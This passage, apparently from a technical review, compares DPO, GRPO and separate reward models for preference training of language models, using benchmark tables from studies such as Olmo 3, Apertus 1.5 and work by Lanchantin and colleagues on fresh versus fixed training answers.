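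They attribute the lower accuracy to the implicit reward depending more on exact wording. A separate reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, which partly reflects its meaning, whereas an implicit reward adds up changes in the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. If training makes "I agree" a more likely opening, other openings must become less likely, including ones with a similar meaning, such as "Definitely".

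To test this, they trained models to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. On paraphrases of these answers, the separate reward models were right every time and the implicit rewards only about 2% of the time. They also tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on more realistic data, because real datasets contain much more varied wording. The table shows how often each kind of reward ranked a pair correctly.

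| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | A different mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

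Separate reward models generalised better than DPO's implicit reward to new wording, but not to new subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was about 10 points more accurate on mathematics and code. So the common claim that separate reward models generalise better is too broad.

Ranking accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how well a policy writes. Tang and colleagues found that policies trained offline ranked fixed pairs better than policies trained online, but wrote worse answers. Still, sensitivity to wording could harm a policy directly if raising the probability of one good answer lowers the probability of good answers worded differently.

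### When the policy or the reward model is too limited

The two routes also stop being equivalent when one of the models cannot represent what it has to learn. Shi, Song and colleagues worked out which route does better in that case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation, in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025).

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
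|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Both routes find the best policy | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | The two-stage route is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can be better |

In the three-answer example from Gopalan and colleagues, where DPO made the best answer less likely, only the policy is too limited. If the policy and the reward model are both limited but can represent exactly the same rewards, DPO and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model give the same result. In that case, DPO with fresh labelled answers can do better than either.

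Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers and limited the reward model by training only its last layers. Reinforcement learning did better than DPO with the true reward and a limited policy, while DPO did better with a limited reward model and a fully trainable policy. DPO also did better when both were limited, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

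DPO also used fresh answers in these tests, so freshness doesn't explain the results. But those answers had to be labelled, presumably using the true reward. If so, DPO had better feedback than the limited reward model could provide, and the tests don't show that DPO would win with the same fixed pairs.

### How much data DPO needs to catch up

A reward model may also need fewer pairs. Suppose the true reward depends on only $k$ of the $d$ features that a model computes from an answer. Shi and colleagues prove, for a simplified task with two-token answers, that with $n$ pairs the squared errors of the learned rewards are about

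$$\frac{k \log d}{n} \;\text{ for a reward model}, \qquad \frac{d}{n} \;\text{ for DPO}$$

The policy needs more data because the value of the first token depends on what the reference model would write next, so almost all the features can matter.

This advantage is larger when fewer features matter. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama has 4,096 features in its final representation, according to Liu and colleagues. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which 4.2% to 7.5% of features were enough for an effective reward model. At 5%, DPO would need about 2.4 times as many pairs as the reward model for the same error, ignoring constant factors. If only ten features mattered, it would need about 49 times as many. The reward model's result also requires a search over sets of features that is impractical at this size. The guarantee for a practical method is weaker and improves more slowly with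 extra data than DPO's.

In an experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, the reward model began to rank answers better than DPO as the number of pairs fell. This fits the prediction that DPO catches up when there is plenty of data.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) supports the same prediction for simple linear rewards and policies. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, the error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for the two-stage route and $d_P/n$ for DPO, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs and $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the numbers of parameters in the reward model and the policy. If $d_R = 1{,}000$ and $d_P = 10{,}000$, DPO has the smaller error with more than about 100,000 pairs, again ignoring constants.

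There is less evidence for this in trained language models. The gap that Swamy and colleagues measured did not shrink as they added human labels. They suggest that shrinking it on summarisation would need far more labels than their dataset contained, which is possible but untested.

### When the reward model is poor

There is stronger evidence that a poor reward model can remove the advantage. Besides the GPT-2 experiment, Shi and colleagues point to the original DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues, in which DPO did better than PPO. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a weak reward model, but that cannot be the whole reason, because in the paper's film-review experiment DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward.

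A reward model can also be good on some prompts and poor on others. This matters because the two-stage route has the advantage of being able to use unlabelled prompts. Ivison and colleagues raised their model's GSM8K score from 46% to 62% with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set. When they used a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, prompts from other sources gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own.

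They saw a much larger drop with a Llama 3 model, which averaged 61.3 before preference training, 64.1 after DPO, and 65.8 after PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model. When they replaced some of the UltraFeedback prompts with mathematics and coding prompts, PPO's average fell to 58.9, lower than before preference training. The reward model was trained only on UltraFeedback, and Razin and colleagues found that such models rank answers to mathematics and coding prompts poorly. However, the same change lowered the Llama 2 model's average by only 0.4 points, so the reward model was probably not the only cause. Before using new kinds of prompts, a developer should test the reward model on labelled answers to similar prompts.

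## If both methods use fresh answers, does the choice of loss still matter?

The choice of loss usually matters less than whether the answers are fresh. When researchers trained a model on fresh answers using either the DPO loss or GRPO, the results mostly differed by a few points, and neither loss was always better. In the most direct comparison, replacing fixed answers with fresh ones improved DPO by 5 points on mathematics and 23 on chat. The benefit was much smaller in a later project whose fixed answers came from stronger models.

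### Refreshing the answers more or less often

Lanchantin and colleagues made that comparison by varying how often they gave the latest weights to the copy of the model that writes the answers. They did so after every training update (online), at longer intervals (semi-online) or not at all (offline).

All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, a large public collection, and the 1,000 chat prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The table gives accuracy on mathematics and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

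| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

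Every run that refreshed its answers beat offline DPO on all four benchmarks. Changing the loss from online DPO to GRPO lowered the MATH-500 score by 0.6 points and the AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.7. On Arena-Hard, GRPO scored 3.9 points higher than online DPO with GPT-4o as the judge, but 5.1 points lower with an older version of GPT-4. These results are weak evidence that either loss is better than the other.

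The chat runs isolate the effect of fresh answers well, because all the DPO runs used the same settings and the same frozen reference model. In the mathematics runs, the researchers also refreshed the reference model during semi-online and online DPO, but not during offline DPO. Refreshing the reference model may explain some of the 5-point gain on MATH-500.

Semi-online training is more efficient because the model that generates the answers doesn't need new weights after every update. With 64 prompts per update and a refresh every 100 updates, it can answer 6,400 prompts in parallel before it needs new weights. The efficiency gain depends on the software and hardware, and Lanchantin and colleagues do not measure it.

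Answers can also become too old. Refreshing the answers every 100 updates worked on mathematics but made training unstable on chat. The chat runs used 32 prompts per update, so 100 updates would have gone through the 1,000 prompts about three times.

### Why the two losses give similar results

GRPO learns from every answer in a group, while DPO usually learns from two. To see whether the unused answers matter, Lanchantin and colleagues averaged the DPO loss over every pair of one right and one wrong answer. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the loss for a prompt is

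$$\frac{1}{k(G-k)} \sum_{\text{right } y_w}\; \sum_{\text{wrong } y_l} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x, y_w, y_l)$$

This worked no better than using one of those pairs at random.

The formula suggests why. On average, a randomly chosen pair has the same loss and gradient as all the pairs together. Using every pair only makes each update less noisy, and averaging over the 64 prompts in a batch already removes much of the noise. The result also suggests that GraphDPO's lead of about 5 points over DPO did not come only from using more pairs.

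DPO and GRPO can also push the policy in the same direction. When the policy and the reference model are identical, every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The update from the all-pairs loss is then

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are again the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. GRPO's update for a prompt is also a multiple of $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$.

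In the online mathematics runs, the reference model and the copy that wrote the answers both received the latest weights after every update. The implicit rewards were therefore zero each time DPO computed its gradient. Apart from noise and GRPO's small KL penalty, the two losses differed mainly in how much weight they gave each prompt. DPO gives the same weight to every prompt that has both right and wrong answers. The version of GRPO in these experiments, like Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so it gives less weight to prompts whose answers are mostly right or mostly wrong.

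This argument doesn't apply to the chat runs, where the reference model stayed frozen and DPO used only the best and worst answers. That may be why the two losses differed more on chat.

Combining the losses has given mixed results. Lanchantin and colleagues added GRPO to the all-pairs DPO loss and saw no substantial difference, but they gave GRPO a weight of only 0.01 or less. *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) started from GRPO and added a DPO-style term over pairs of better and worse answers. In three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on GSM8K, accuracy on GSM8K changed by at most 0.2 points, but the average over six other mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.5 to 2.0 points.

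The extra term may have helped by correcting a weakness in Yari and Koto's version of GRPO. That version divides each answer's update by the answer's length, so each token in a long wrong answer gets only a small penalty. Lanchantin and colleagues had already removed this division. Yari and Koto also rewarded formatting and accurate statements of confidence, so two answers that were both right could still form a useful pair.

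### Training on one task and testing on the other

The source of the feedback had a much larger effect than the loss. Lanchantin and colleagues trained models with online DPO on mathematics, on chat, or on both, and tested each model on both tasks. GPT-4o again judged the chat answers.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
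| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone lowered the MATH-500 score by 12.4 points. Training on mathematics alone raised both chat scores slightly, perhaps because the chat benchmarks include some mathematics and coding questions. Training on both tasks together kept almost all of the gain in mathematics and did slightly better on chat than training on chat alone.

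When models were trained in two stages, the order mattered. A model trained on chat last lost all its gains in mathematics. The two-stage models' high chat scores may partly reflect more data, since their second stage used 100,000 samples and the chat-only model used 1,000 prompts. To save computation, the researchers ran these tests only with DPO, so the results do not show whether GRPO would transfer better.

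### Can GRPO also use old answers?

Lanchantin and colleagues used only one starting model. They ran GRPO only on fresh answers, so their experiments cannot show whether it would work as well with old answers as DPO did. The proof that PPO's probability ratio corrects for slightly old answers does not carry over to GRPO, because it assumes a separate advantage for each token.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) tested this on five models. Each run made 4,096 updates, with a refresh every 4 or 1,024 updates. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

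| Model | GRPO, refreshed every 4 updates | GRPO, refreshed every 1,024 updates | Modified GRPO, refreshed every 1,024 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a 7B model | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |

With the usual loss, training on old answers lowered scores by 4 to 9 points. As the policy moves away from the model that wrote the answers, more tokens have probability ratios outside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, and those tokens contribute less to learning. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored early progress, but training later collapsed.

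Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to wrong answers. Repeated updates can make one token in a wrong answer thousands of times less likely than when the model wrote it. GRPO then keeps lowering the probability of the later tokens, even though the current policy would almost never write the text that precedes them. The modified version uses the wider clipping range and ignores a wrong answer once one of its tokens has become this much less likely.

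The change recovered the lost accuracy on four of the five models and most of it on the fifth. Training was on average 1.5 times as fast as with refreshing every 4 updates, because the system switched between writing answers and updating the policy only a few times. On programming, the modified version took 45.7 hours instead of 98.9 and reached 38.6% accuracy instead of 39.3%.

Even with the modified loss, refreshing the answers a few times helped. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 48.0% with four batches of answers and 45.7% when every answer came from the starting model. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers report each run's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks they use to compare the methods.

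### What 240 runs on Qwen models show

Li compared more losses in about 240 runs, all training Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.2% on GSM8K before training, 49.1% after DPO, 54.4% after SFT and 58.0% after training with a variant of GRPO.

DPO trained on preference pairs collected beforehand and GRPO trained on fresh answers, so the 8.9-point gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the loss alone. SFT also used fixed data and beat DPO by 5.3 points, so fresh answers weren't necessary to improve on DPO here. GRPO took about 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.33 for DPO.

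The advantage may depend on model size. At 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 32.5%, slightly below DPO's 34.0%. Li gives no reinforcement learning results at 3 or 7 billion parameters, which is an important gap because the ranking of the offline methods changed considerably at 7 billion.

Five 1.5-billion-parameter models, each trained with a different method, differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder test, where they all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. The models had trained only on GSM8K, so the MATH result shows that the differences did not transfer to harder problems. The choice of loss could still matter when a model trains on hard problems.

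Li tested 20 versions of the DPO loss with five runs each, and none was significantly better than the original after correction for the number of comparisons. The best was ORPO, which adds an SFT term and has no reference model. It averaged 53.9%, compared with 49.8% for DPO in these runs.

That 4.1-point difference could be real. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the difference between two equally noisy averages of five runs has a standard error of about 1.4 points. With such a strict significance threshold, this test would usually miss a true difference of 4 points. The result is evidence against very large improvements from a new DPO loss, but it doesn't support Li's estimate that the loss accounts for only about 1 point.

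One of the 20 versions is labelled "online DPO" and scored 48.4%. It probably did not use fresh answers, because its runs took at most 27 minutes on one GPU, while GRPO took about 84 minutes on two.

### Evidence from larger models and other tasks

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models released that year, reports a comparison in which fresh answers helped DPO much less. The developers tried four ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. They used one set of benchmarks during development and held out another.

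| Training | Development benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Offline and online pairs together | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Online DPO scored only 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than offline DPO. A likely reason is the quality of the fixed data. The developers collected answers from 24 models with up to 675 billion parameters and paired the best answers with the worst. By contrast, the offline runs by Lanchantin and colleagues used only answers from the starting model. The small gap fits the earlier evidence that a model can learn a lot from fixed answers when they are better than its own.

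The training settings mattered about as much as fresh answers. In one set of runs, offline DPO gained 3.7 points, while online DPO from the same checkpoint gained between 3.2 and 4.4 depending on the learning rate, so a poor learning rate could cancel the benefit of fresh answers.

A small change to the loss, averaging log-probabilities over the tokens in each answer, also helped. On an earlier Apertus model, it raised the best gain from offline DPO from 4.1 to 5.5 points. Each figure is the best from a search over many settings, so the difference may be partly luck, but it is another reason not to assume that all DPO losses are equivalent.

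The developers used online DPO alone for the final 8-billion-parameter model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, online DPO alone led to short, brittle answers, so they used offline DPO first and then online DPO.

GRPO had a small advantage in a test with real users. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models to play characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They compared online DPO and GRPO, starting from the same checkpoint and using the same training data. GRPO raised "engagement breadth", which measures how regularly people used the product, by 1.52%. This is a relative change, so a person who used the product on 20% of days would use it on about 20.3%.

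The researchers think GRPO did better because it uses the scores of all the answers. They switched to it, but add that other design choices can matter more. In another test, they kept the loss the same and compared prompts from recent conversations with those from conversations with older models. The recent prompts raised engagement breadth by 1.6% and "engagement depth", the average amount of use among people who used the product at all, by 10.6%. Both runs sampled new answers, so this test shows the value of recent prompts. Engagement is an imperfect measure of answer quality.

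*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compared PPO, GRPO, and DPO with fresh pairs on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, using the same reward model for all three. GRPO gave the best overall results, but training the models to write out their reasoning before answering improved results with every loss.

GRPO does not always outperform DPO. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model to write plans for another system to carry out. The success rate was 21% with DPO and 18% with GRPO. The researchers suggest that DPO suited the task better because reward sizes varied between instructions. This explanation is doubtful because standard GRPO, like DPO, compares plans for the same instruction, and it also rescales their rewards.

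### How much of the gap comes from each?

We can use the results from Lanchantin and colleagues to roughly divide the gap between offline DPO and online GRPO into the part that comes from replacing fixed answers with fresh ones and the part that comes from then changing the loss.

| Benchmark | Total gap | From fresh answers | From the change of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +4.4 | +5.0 | −0.6 |
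| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge | +19.7 | +23.4 | −3.7 |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge | +16.1 | +12.2 | +3.9 |

Fresh answers account for the whole gap on the first two benchmarks and about three-quarters of it on the third. These shares apply to one 8-billion-parameter model that generated its own fixed answers. When the fixed answers are better, as in *Apertus 1.5*, fresh answers add much less, and changing the loss can matter as much as using fresh answers.

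The division between the effects of fresh answers and the loss could also be different if we changed the loss first. Checking this would require running GRPO on fixed answers, which Lanchantin and colleagues did not do. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary GRPO would do poorly on fixed answers and their modified version much better, so the benefit of fresh answers depends partly on the loss. Li's 8.9-point gap cannot be divided in this way because the study does not clearly test the DPO loss on fresh answers.

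## When a task can be scored automatically, what does preference training still add?

Preference training can still improve a model that also learns from an automatic checker, mainly in skills that reinforcement learning barely improves. In a direct test on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, DPO raised the average score by 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and by 2.2 points with it, though two of the ten benchmarks accounted for half of the 2.2-point gain. The evidence is thinner for agents, which use tools over many steps, but in one test DPO matched reinforcement learning while using much less compute per training step.

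### Two questions about the same stage

For a developer with a checker, how much DPO adds can depend heavily on whether the model will also go through reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems after SFT, 70% after DPO, and 75% after DPO and reinforcement learning. DPO improved the SFT model by ten points, but if reinforcement learning straight after SFT would also have reached 75%, DPO added nothing to the final score.

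Many developers publish scores after each stage of training. Readers can compare the scores before and after DPO to see what it adds to SFT. To measure whether DPO still improves the model after reinforcement learning, developers also need a run that skips DPO.

### Why DPO might add little

A preference pair records that one answer is right and another is wrong, but not how often the model solves the problem. If the model solves one problem once in eight attempts and another seven times in eight, each problem can supply one pair. DPO at first gives both pairs the same weight, although the model has far more to gain on the harder problem.

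GRPO doesn't fully use the success rate either, because its multiplier is the same for both problems. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO and GRPO scored almost the same on mathematics. So losing the success rate probably makes little difference when the answers are fresh and the checker is reliable.

A fixed set of pairs also goes out of date as the policy stops making the mistakes in it. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that fixed comparisons can hide ranking errors that answers from the current policy would expose.

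Finally, the preferred answer in a pair may not have been chosen for correctness. Olmo 3 Think's pairs preferred a large Qwen3 model's answers to a small one's. According to *Olmo 3*, the two models averaged 83.2 and 35.1 on ten benchmarks. If each model matched its average on the training prompts, and their successes were independent, only the preferred answer would be right in just 54% of the pairs. Both answers would be right in 29%, both would be wrong in 11%, and only the rejected answer would be right in 6%.

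Such pairs are an inefficient way to teach correctness, but they can teach things a checker doesn't score. This is one reason DPO might still help a model that is also trained with reinforcement learning.

### How reinforcement learning became the usual choice

In 2024, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* used a checker only to build DPO pairs from right and wrong solutions. *Tulu 3*, from the same year, applied DPO after SFT and ended with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, DPO on the original Tülu 3 preference data added about eight points on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, before any reinforcement learning.

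DeepSeek-R1 shifted attention to reinforcement learning in 2025. Its developers used GRPO, and they trained one version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Most open projects that built reasoning models around this time left out preference training. The Olmo 3 developers name SmolLM3 as an exception, but SmolLM3's developers used DPO without reinforcement learning.

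The Olmo 3 developers used both DPO and reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model with an average score of 70.3 fell to 64.5 after further SFT on answers from the large Qwen3 model, but rose to 72.9 when it was instead trained with DPO on pairs that had the same answers as the chosen responses.

### What each stage added to Olmo 3

The table gives scores for two 32-billion-parameter models after each stage. Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. AIME and OMEGA contain difficult mathematics problems, ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks, and GPQA contains advanced science questions. IFBench, like IFEval, tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

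| Benchmark | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| OMEGA | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 42.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
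| GPQA | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 41.3 | 47.9 | 48.6 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO improves scores after SFT, even on tasks with checkable answers. On LiveCodeBench, it added 6.1 points to the Think model and 14.2 to the Instruct model, more than reinforcement learning added afterwards. Instruct gained more than Think on most tasks, perhaps because it started much lower.

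Reinforcement learning raised scores more than DPO did on following precise instructions for Think, where DPO had slightly lowered both scores, and on AIME 2025 for Instruct. On chat, however, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 scores by 9.5 and 27.5 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered them by 4.4 and 9.9.

These gains depend on the order of the stages. DPO came first, so it may have fixed problems that reinforcement learning could also have fixed.

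### The same reinforcement learning, with and without DPO

The developers tested what DPO adds before reinforcement learning by running 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, once from the SFT version and once from the DPO version. They used a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. Their full set of about 105,000 prompts covered mathematics, code, precise instructions and chat. A language model judged the chat answers, so not all the rewards were verifiable.

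| Benchmark | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RL | SFT + DPO + RL | Gain from DPO without RL | Gain from DPO with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| BigBenchHard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 | −0.4 | +3.6 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 | +2.8 | +7.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 | +2.7 | −0.2 |
| AGI Eval | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 | +1.9 | +1.6 |
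| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 | +5.1 | +1.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 | +5.0 | +3.2 |
| HumanEvalPlus | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 | +3.2 | +2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Average | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 | +2.6 | +2.2 |

On average, DPO helped almost as much with reinforcement learning as without it, but half of its 2.2-point gain with reinforcement learning came from GPQA and BigBenchHard, where reinforcement learning lowered the SFT model's score and raised the DPO model's. Across the other eight benchmarks, DPO's average gain was 2.9 points without reinforcement learning and 1.4 with it, so reinforcement learning replaced about half of the gain.

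The developers trained each version only once, and GPQA was the noisiest benchmark in their set. When they tested the same model repeatedly, its GPQA scores varied by about 1.5 points (one standard deviation). That variation is too small to explain the 7.5-point gap, but a second training run might still give a different result.

The developers also write that the run that started from the SFT model never overtook the one that started from the DPO model. In the table, the SFT run finishes ahead by 0.2 points on ZebraLogic and 0.5 on IFEval, but these differences are smaller than the usual variation between tests of one model. The developers' claim that reinforcement learning brings greater improvements after DPO has less support. The average rose by 1.4 points from the DPO model and by 1.8 from the SFT model, so the DPO run finished with the higher average because it was already ahead.

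DPO without reinforcement learning also scored slightly higher than reinforcement learning without DPO, at 72.7 against 71.9, even though reinforcement learning took much more computation. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, writing answers during reinforcement learning took about 14 times as much computation as updating the policy, and the final run lasted about 15 days, or six when the developers repeated it with faster software. DPO needed one pass over pairs of answers that other models had already written.

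A longer reinforcement learning run could reverse this ranking. The developers extended the 32-billion-parameter model's run from 750 steps to 2,300, and its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1. Performance was still improving when they stopped.

### Where DPO's gain survives

*Olmo 3* explains the results by what reinforcement learning does to each skill:

- **Reinforcement learning does not improve the skill.** The DPO model keeps its lead. The example is AlpacaEval 2.
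- **Reinforcement learning trains the skill directly.** Both starting points reach about the same score. The example is OMEGA, whose training problems made up about half of the mathematics prompts.
- **Reinforcement learning trains the skill, but DPO has already captured most of the gain.** The SFT model nearly catches up. The example is AIME 2025, where the gap shrank from 5.1 points to 1.8.

IFEval fits the second pattern. About 30,000 of the prompts gave precise instructions that a program could check. DPO had lowered the IFEval score before reinforcement learning, but both models finished above 82. The gap also narrowed on LiveCodeBench, but partly because reinforcement learning lowered the DPO model's score by 1.7 points.

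A gain from DPO that lasts for 1,000 training steps may disappear in a longer run. By 2,300 steps, the 32-billion-parameter Think model's AlpacaEval 2 score had fallen from 74.2 to 69.1, its score before DPO. DPO may still have helped, because the score could have ended lower if the same training had started from the SFT model.

The developers suggest that DPO also gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to learn from. They measured pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem succeeds. The DPO model's answers were less varied than the SFT model's, yet its pass@K on AIME was higher for up to 32 attempts. If DPO raises the success rate on a problem from 0.5% to 5%, the chance of at least one correct answer in a group of eight attempts rises from 4% to 34%. This benefit is plausible, but it should make reinforcement learning more productive after DPO. In the 1,000-step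 comparison, reinforcement learning was slightly less productive after DPO.

They also checked whether the choice of training problems explained the difference. Before each run, they had removed problems that the starting model solved in more than five of eight attempts, so the two runs used different problems. When they trained the SFT model on the problems selected for the DPO model, it did about as well as before.

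The model that scores highest after DPO isn't always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the developers limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers in chat data to 100 tokens. Compared with a model trained without the limit, the resulting model wrote shorter answers and scored lower on mathematics, but its reinforcement learning was steadier and it scored higher afterwards. The developers suspect that shorter answers made better use of the 7-billion-parameter model's limit of 8,000 tokens per answer.

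### New solutions or more reliable ones?

The pass@K results suggest that DPO helped Olmo 3 solve problems that the SFT model could hardly solve. In other projects, DPO has mostly made existing abilities more reliable. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains agents to write formal reasoning that a program can check. Its 4-billion-parameter SFT and DPO models each solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO model alone solved another 25, and the SFT model alone solved another 8, a net gain of 17 for DPO.

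The 27-billion-parameter model solved seven problems it had previously failed and still solved every problem it had solved before. Its rate of verified correct answers rose by 4.6 percentage points, so it more consistently used abilities it already had. Greater consistency is less useful than new solutions to a developer who can check every answer and try again, but it is more useful to someone who needs the first attempt to be right.

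Reinforcement learning after SFT often has the same limit. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) tested GRPO on agents that work with images and tools, using models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 4.5, 1.2 and 2.0 points respectively, but the chance of at least one success in four attempts rose by only 2.3, 0.0 and 1.8 points.

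DPO sometimes helps more than GRPO, possibly because of where its chosen answers come from. GRPO can reinforce only answers that the policy samples, but a preference pair can include one that the policy would almost never write. Olmo 3's chosen answers, for example, came from a stronger model.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tests whether models answer from a given text even when it conflicts with what they learned earlier. The researchers compared nine training recipes from one starting checkpoint, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. GRPO raised the reward score but improved this skill only a little. SFT on conflicting texts helped more, and DPO helped most, nearly reaching the maximum score on questions like those in its training data.

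The researchers limit their conclusion about GRPO to models that rarely produce the wanted answer on the training questions, so there is almost nothing to reward. They also cite an earlier study in which GRPO beat DPO at making a 14-billion-parameter model's written reasoning faithful, so the ranking may not hold for larger models or related skills.

### Why agents are a harder case

An agent may search the web, read pages, run code and talk to a user before it finishes a task, so one attempt, often called a trajectory, can take dozens of steps. Reinforcement learning needs many fresh attempts throughout training, which makes it attractive to train on a stored set of preference pairs instead.

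Pairs of whole attempts are less reliable, however. Suppose an agent can follow either of two plans, one with a 60% chance of success and the other with a 40% chance. If it tries each plan once, exactly one attempt succeeds 52% of the time, and in 31% of those cases the successful attempt used the worse plan. Collecting many pairs would average out this luck, but long attempts take a lot of time and compute to collect. The failed attempt may also contain mostly good steps, but DPO lowers the probability of the whole attempt.

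Preference training can also use feedback from automatic tests. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) describes its method as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but it updates the model using the DPO loss. The researchers sampled 16 attempts at each of 817 software problems, some with guidance, and used unit tests to tell which attempts worked. They then trained a Qwen 2.5 model for one pass over 8,186 attempts.

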